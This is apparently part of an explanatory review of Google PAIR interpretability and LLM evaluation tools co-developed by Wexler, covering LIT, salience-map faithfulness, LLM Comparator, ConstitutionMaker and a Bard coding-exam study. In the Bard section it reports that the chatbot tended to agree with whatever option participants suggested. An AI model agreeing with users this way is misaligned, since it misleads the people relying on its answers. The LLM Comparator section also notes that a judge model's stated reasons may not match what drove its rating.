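The LIT paper demonstrates the tool on three models. As with the What-If Tool's case studies, the authors chose the examples, so they show what LIT can do but not how often it succeeds. Some of the examples support their conclusions much better than others.

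The first model classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. A search for the word "not" found 56 sentences, and the model classified all of them correctly. This doesn't rule out occasional errors, since a model that got one such sentence in 20 wrong would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score on 56.

The authors looked further at one negative review: "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." A salience map suggested that "not" and "ultimate" mattered most. Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and changing "ultimate" to "worst" made it mildly positive. The second edit is more informative, though it tests only one sentence, because a model that simply treated "not" as a negative word would not be expected to classify "not the worst" as positive.

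The second demonstration is the most convincing because it measures a whole subset of examples, uses sentences that other researchers wrote, and anyone with the model can repeat it. Tenney and colleagues tested a coreference model, which works out whom a pronoun refers to, such as whether "she" means the technician or the customer. They ran it on Winogender, a public test set, and selected occupations in which fewer than 25% of US workers are women. When the occupation was the right answer, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns only 37.5%. The result shows that the model does worse when the answer goes against the stereotype, but it doesn't show how the model came to do so.

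The third model summarizes news stories. It wrongly wrote that the cricketer Alastair Cook had been replaced as captain "by former captain". LIT showed that the model had given the word "by" a probability of 28.7% at that point. The authors then retrieved the 25 training examples most similar to the error. These contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" 3 times, which they took as a sign that the training data had biased the model toward the phrase.

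This is a reasonable guess, but a search for text similar to a sentence about captains will find the word "captain" whatever caused the error. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether it still makes the error.

### Can users trust a salience map?

LIT offers several kinds of salience map, and critics have raised objections to salience maps in general. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, summarizes the main objections to their use on images. Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps can be insensitive to a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels with the highest scores, retrained the models, and found that several methods did little better than a random ranking. Other researchers changed the maps by altering images in ways that people cannot see.

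In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven language models on four English text tasks. They kept the 20% of each text that an explanation rated most important, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They then did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method, the explanation usually did worse than the random selections.

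Fourteen of those 18 cases involved gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each word's internal representation. The gradient method often gave the highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence and ignored words like "gorgeous".

But the result depends heavily on the test. One explanation for a Llama 3.2 model beat 86.4% of random selections when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the unimportant words, but only 42.6% when they replaced those words with words from other texts. Deletion leaves fragments unlike anything the model saw in training, so a changed prediction may only show that the model handles fragments badly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if the model's training covered the kind of altered input the explanation relies on.

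For a Qwen model on the same task, the figure was about 77% either way. Basu and Chakraborty recommend running both tests and trusting an explanation more when they agree. Another option is to plant a misleading clue in the training data and check which methods find it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) did this with text classifiers and found that some settings earlier work had dismissed performed better than the ones that work had recommended.

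A salience map is best used as a source of guesses to test. In the 2020 post, Wexler and Tenney show a map in which the word "laughable" seems to make a movie review's score more positive. A LIT user can delete the word and see how the score changes. Even a map that looks sensible needs testing, because Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between how well explanations matched people's own reasons and how well they did in the tests. LIT's main advantage over a salience map alone is that it lets users edit the text on the same screen.

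### LIT since 2020

The first version of LIT could handle about 10,000 examples at once, enough for a small test set, but a slice making up one in 1,000 examples would contain only about ten. LIT's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), which Wexler edited, still gave this limit, with the hope of reaching 50,000 to 100,000. Version 0.5 improved performance on datasets of up to 100,000 examples, as Wang (2022) announced in *LIT v0.5 Release*.

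That release also changed the name to the Learning Interpretability Tool, because LIT now covered images and tables as well as text. Version 0.4 had added preliminary support for images and tables in November 2021, along with TCAV, partial dependence plots and separate classification thresholds for different slices of data, according to PAIR's *Releases*. Version 0.5 added a display based on Facets Dive, and with these additions LIT could do much of what Wexler's earlier tools did.

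Wexler announced LIT versions 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on PAIR's *lit-annoucements* mailing list, and version 0.3 came out on the day of his NLP Summit talk. In July 2022 he used the list to recruit LIT users for a study. When version 1.0 came out in September 2023, Google named him as one of ten contributors.

Sequence Salience, LIT's main addition for chatbots and other text generators, shows how much each earlier word, sentence or paragraph affected the text a model produced, so users can see which part of a prompt made a difference. Wexler did not co-write the 2024 paper on it, which PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* credits to Tenney, Mullins, Du, Pandya, Kahng and Dixon.

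Version 1.3 of the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) supports Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. SourceForge (2024) dates its files to 22 October 2024. An earlier release already supported Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, so the main changes were support for Gemini and an easier way to run LIT on Google's cloud service.

Google released LIT version 1.3.1, a small update, on 20 December 2024 (*lit-nlp 1.3.1*, 2024), and it was still the latest version in July 2026. The code repository showed an update in December 2025, and Google PAIR had not archived it by August 2026. PAIR still describes LIT as "under active development by a small team", but "maintained" would be more accurate because the tool had gone 19 months without a release.

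## Tools for large language models: studies with users

Developers can count a classifier's errors and compare them across slices of the data because each prediction is either right or wrong. This is harder with a large language model, which writes free text in response to requests, such as "plan my vacation", that have no single right answer. Developers can also change the model's behavior without retraining it by rewriting its prompt, the instructions it is given. Wexler's papers from 2023 and 2024 address the resulting problems of finding out what a collection of text contains, comparing two models' writing, turning complaints about a chatbot into instructions, and measuring whether a chatbot helps engineers.

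Wexler was not the first author of any of these five papers. Four of them include a study with users recruited at one large technology company, evidently Google. These participants probably knew more about AI than most users, and they may have judged a colleague's tool more favorably than outsiders would.

### AutoHistograms

Facets can chart age or occupation because each already has a column in the table, but a collection of chatbot conversations has no such columns, so somebody has to choose what to count. *Automatic Histograms* (Reif, Qian and colleagues, 2024) introduced AutoHistograms, a tool that makes an initial choice. Wexler is third of the paper's four authors.

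AutoHistograms collects the nouns and numbers in a dataset and keeps the 2,000 most frequent. A language model turns each term into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for terms with related meanings. The tool groups terms with similar embeddings, such as "covid 19" and "the flu". A language model then names the group, in this case "infectious diseases". A chart shows how many examples mention each term. Users can also ask for a new category, such as body parts, and choose from the terms the tool suggests.

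Ten people who work with text data each spent about 20 minutes exploring a set of chatbot responses to medical questions. They weren't told the subject, but all ten identified it quickly. Six commented on the chart of diseases, in which "cancer" appeared 144 times and the next term only 14. Four searched for the word "advice", which turned up worrying examples, including a response that recommended lemon and tea right after a disclaimer about not being a doctor.

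These sessions show that people can learn the tool quickly and use it to find real problems. But there was no comparison group, and anyone who read a few of the responses would probably have recognized medical questions too. The limit of 2,000 terms also makes it harder to find small, surprising groups of examples, which is one of the tool's purposes. In a large dataset, a fringe remedy that comes up in five conversations may be too rare to appear in any chart.

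### LLM Comparator

Developers who have trained a new version of a language model often use another language model to judge it. The judge compares two responses to the same prompt, one from the new model (A) and one from an older model (B), and gives a rating from 1.5 (A is much better) to -1.5 (B is much better). Developers usually repeat this several times and average the ratings, and A wins if the average is above 0.3. Over hundreds or thousands of prompts, this produces a single number, such as a 56% win rate, but developers can't tell from it what to fix.

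*LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that breaks down how often model A's responses beat model B's. Wexler is fifth of the ten authors. One panel shows when A wins, by type of prompt. Another shows why, by sorting the judge's written reasons into themes such as "is more concise" and counting them for each model. A third shows how the responses differ, for example in length or in phrases that one model uses much more often. PAIR's public example compares two versions of Google's language model Gemma. The newer version won on most types of prompt, used more bulleted lists and never began a response with "Sure", whereas the older one often did.

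Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use the tool for about 45 minutes each, on evaluations they had recently run. One participant noticed that the new model had answered a coding prompt with code alone, while the older model had also explained it. The participant filtered for coding prompts and quickly found several similar cases. Another participant, who had been searching by hand for refusals containing "I'm sorry", found that phrase and others like it through the theme "Avoids harmful content".

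The study describes what six people did and thought, and some of them had used earlier versions of the tool. Nobody analyzed the same results in a spreadsheet, the usual method, so we can't tell how much the tool added. More than 400 people used it in its first three months, on more than 1,000 comparisons, which is better evidence that it met a need.

The panel of reasons needs the most caution, because the reason a language model writes for its rating may not be what produced that rating. Even the order of the two responses can influence the judge, according to PAIR's project page, *LLM Comparator*. One participant read many examples individually to check that the judge was working correctly.

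PAIR archived the tool's code on 12 February 2026. The team presented the paper in October 2024, but the journal version is dated 2025. No other publication by Wexler dated after 2024 has been found. Google Research's list of his papers omits the journal version, so it may also omit other recent work.

### ConstitutionMaker and ConstitutionalExperts

A developer who dislikes a chatbot's response has to work out what instruction would prevent it. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that turns users' reactions into principles, written rules that it adds to the chatbot's prompt. Wexler is one of the paper's eight authors. The tool changes only the prompt, whereas in Constitutional AI, the method the idea comes from, a model rewrites responses that break a set of principles and developers then train it on the rewritten ones.

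The paper's example is MusicBot, a chatbot that helps people find new music. Its designer chats with it and sees three possible responses at each turn. If she likes one because it ends with a question, she can give it "kudos" and choose one of three suggested reasons or write her own. A language model turns the reason into a principle for the bot to follow. "Critique" does the same for faults. If she complains that the bot did not ask about her tastes, the principle might be to ask which artists she listens to before recommending anything. With "rewrite", she edits the response, and the language model identifies how the two versions differ before writing a principle. She can then rewind the conversation to see whether the bot follows the new principle.

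Fourteen professionals who had written prompts before tried both ConstitutionMaker and a simpler version, which showed one response at a time and had them write the principles themselves. They spent 20 minutes with each version, using one for a vacation planner and the other for a meal planner. The ratings below are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | ConstitutionMaker | Simpler version |
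|---|---|---|
| Principles guide the bot effectively | 5.79 | 4.00 |
| Easy to turn feedback into principles | 5.86 | 3.93 |
| Quick and efficient | 5.86 | 3.64 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 3.00 | 5.21 |
| Principles written per chatbot | 6.78 | 4.42 |

These differences were all statistically significant, and 12 of the 14 participants preferred ConstitutionMaker. Participants did not rate their principles as significantly more diverse.

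Because Petridis and colleagues balanced the order of the two versions and the choice of chatbot, practice or an easier chatbot is unlikely to explain the results. The design therefore supports the claim that ConstitutionMaker led participants to write more principles and find the work easier. The study can't separate the effect of seeing three responses from that of the feedback buttons. But seeing alternatives probably mattered, because kudos produced 40 of the 95 principles, and people using the simpler version mostly wrote principles only when something went wrong.

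The study did not measure whether the chatbots improved. Adding principles can make a chatbot worse, because the model may not follow older ones as the list grows. One participant praised the vacation planner for asking about budget, and the resulting principle made it ask about nothing else. Another participant using the simpler version asked for at least ten recommendations and later for exactly one, and the bot alternated between the two.

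ConstitutionalExperts, a 2024 method by Petridis, Wexler and three others, writes the principles automatically. It uses training examples to improve a prompt, editing one principle at a time instead of rewriting the whole text. It also learns separate prompts for different kinds of input and applies the one that suits each new input.

On six benchmark datasets, the method beat other ways of optimizing prompts by 10.9% on F1, which combines precision and recall. The 4.7% figure in the abstract on Google Research's page is the average gain from adding separate prompts to every method tested. Unlike the ConstitutionMaker study, these benchmarks test whether the principles work. However, F1 needs known right answers to score against, so we can't assume a similar gain in open conversation.

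### An exam with and without Bard

*Take It, Leave It, or Fix It* (Qian and Wexler, 2024), the largest of the user studies, introduced no new tool. It tested whether Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, helped software engineers. Qian and Wexler invited a random sample of 1,400 engineers, and 76 completed the study. Each took a ten-question multiple-choice exam on the company's style rules for Java, a programming language, while thinking aloud to a moderator.

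Participants had two attempts at every question. For five questions, they could use Bard on the first attempt and any source that was not a language model, such as documentation or a search engine, on the second. For the other five, the order was reversed. Qian and Wexler randomized which set came first. Half the questions were "search" questions, with answers stated almost word for word in the style guide, and half were "solve" questions, which asked for a critique of a piece of code. After each question, participants saw the correct answer.

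| Added on the second attempt | Search questions | Solve questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | No significant effect | Novices improved, experts did not |
| Documentation and other sources | Scores improved, especially for experts | No significant effect |

This design is much stronger than the What-If Tool's case studies because it compares the same people with and without each resource. But everyone's second attempt came with a new resource, so some of the novices' improvement could have come from looking at the question again. Qian and Wexler also could not assign expertise at random. They ranked people by measures such as tenure and code written, so some other difference between novices and experts might explain who benefited.

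### Feeling faster while taking longer

Participants spent significantly more time with Bard than with the other sources, partly because Bard was slow and its answers were long. Yet on average they agreed that Bard made them more productive and saved them mental effort and searching. Qian and Wexler suggest that waiting for a reply and reading it felt easier than searching through documentation. Participants were not more satisfied with their work or less frustrated.

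The paper also reports significant agreement with the statement "I complete tasks faster when using Bard", but gives the average as 0.04, where zero is neutral. That is far too small to be significant with 76 people and answers this varied, whereas 0.40 would be significant, so 0.04 is probably a misprint. The other answers still suggest a gap between how efficient people felt and how long they took, but the agreement was mild. The highest average, for less time spent searching, was 0.51, or about half a standard deviation.

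Qian and Wexler also found what they call automation complacency, in which people check an automated system too little and do worse as a result. Many participants pasted questions into Bard without thinking about them. "I guess I'll actually read the question now while Bard is thinking," one said. Participants, especially novices, relied on Bard more as the exam went on, even though they trusted it less after the exam than before it. Experts were more likely than novices to reject Bard's help, but just as likely to give up a correct answer because of its response.

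Much of the participants' trouble came from poor questioning rather than too much reliance on Bard. They averaged 4.89 out of 10, while Bard alone averaged about 7.5 when the researchers gave it the full questions and answer options. The survey software accidentally blocked participants from copying the options, so many asked about one option at a time, and Bard tended to agree with whatever they suggested. Asking it to choose between two options worked better.

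Inexperience or low stakes may also explain some of it. About 61% of participants had rarely or never used such tools for development at work, the session lasted only an hour, and everyone received the same gift whatever their score. Ten questions about one company's style rules are a narrow sample of what engineers do.

### Later studies of AI coding help

Qian and Wexler tested Bard, which Google had renamed Gemini by the time they revised their abstract in April 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced the one they tested, so their results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do for an engineer. However, a later study of more realistic work also found a gap between how fast people felt they worked and their measured speed.

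METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own mature open-source projects. The developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they had forecast a speedup of 20–24%, according to the summary in *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026). The software vendor Larridin reports that even afterward they thought AI had made them 20% faster. This is better evidence than the Bard exam that people misjudge their speed, because METR timed people on work they knew well.

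Other trials found productivity gains. In a trial with 96 Google engineers, AI cut the time for a complex task by about 21%, according to Larridin, though the estimate has a wide margin of error. *From Determinism to Delegation* also cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which AI raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%. The less experienced developers gained most, which fits the novices' improvement with Bard.

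Checking AI output has also remained a problem. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), four engineers used a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little supervision, and none could correctly recall how many functions were in the script it wrote. One made no further changes to the script, explaining, "I trust Cline", the agent's name. Four people are too few to generalize from, and an engineer can judge a script without counting its functions. Participants in a longer study, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), often said they got more done but put more effort into supervising and correcting the AI.

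METR's follow-up found some evidence that newer tools speed developers up, but METR considers its estimate of the size of the speedup unreliable, as Larridin explains. One reason is that who takes part can skew the results. For example, a trial will miss the people who gain most from AI if they refuse to work without it. The other reason is that engineers now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.
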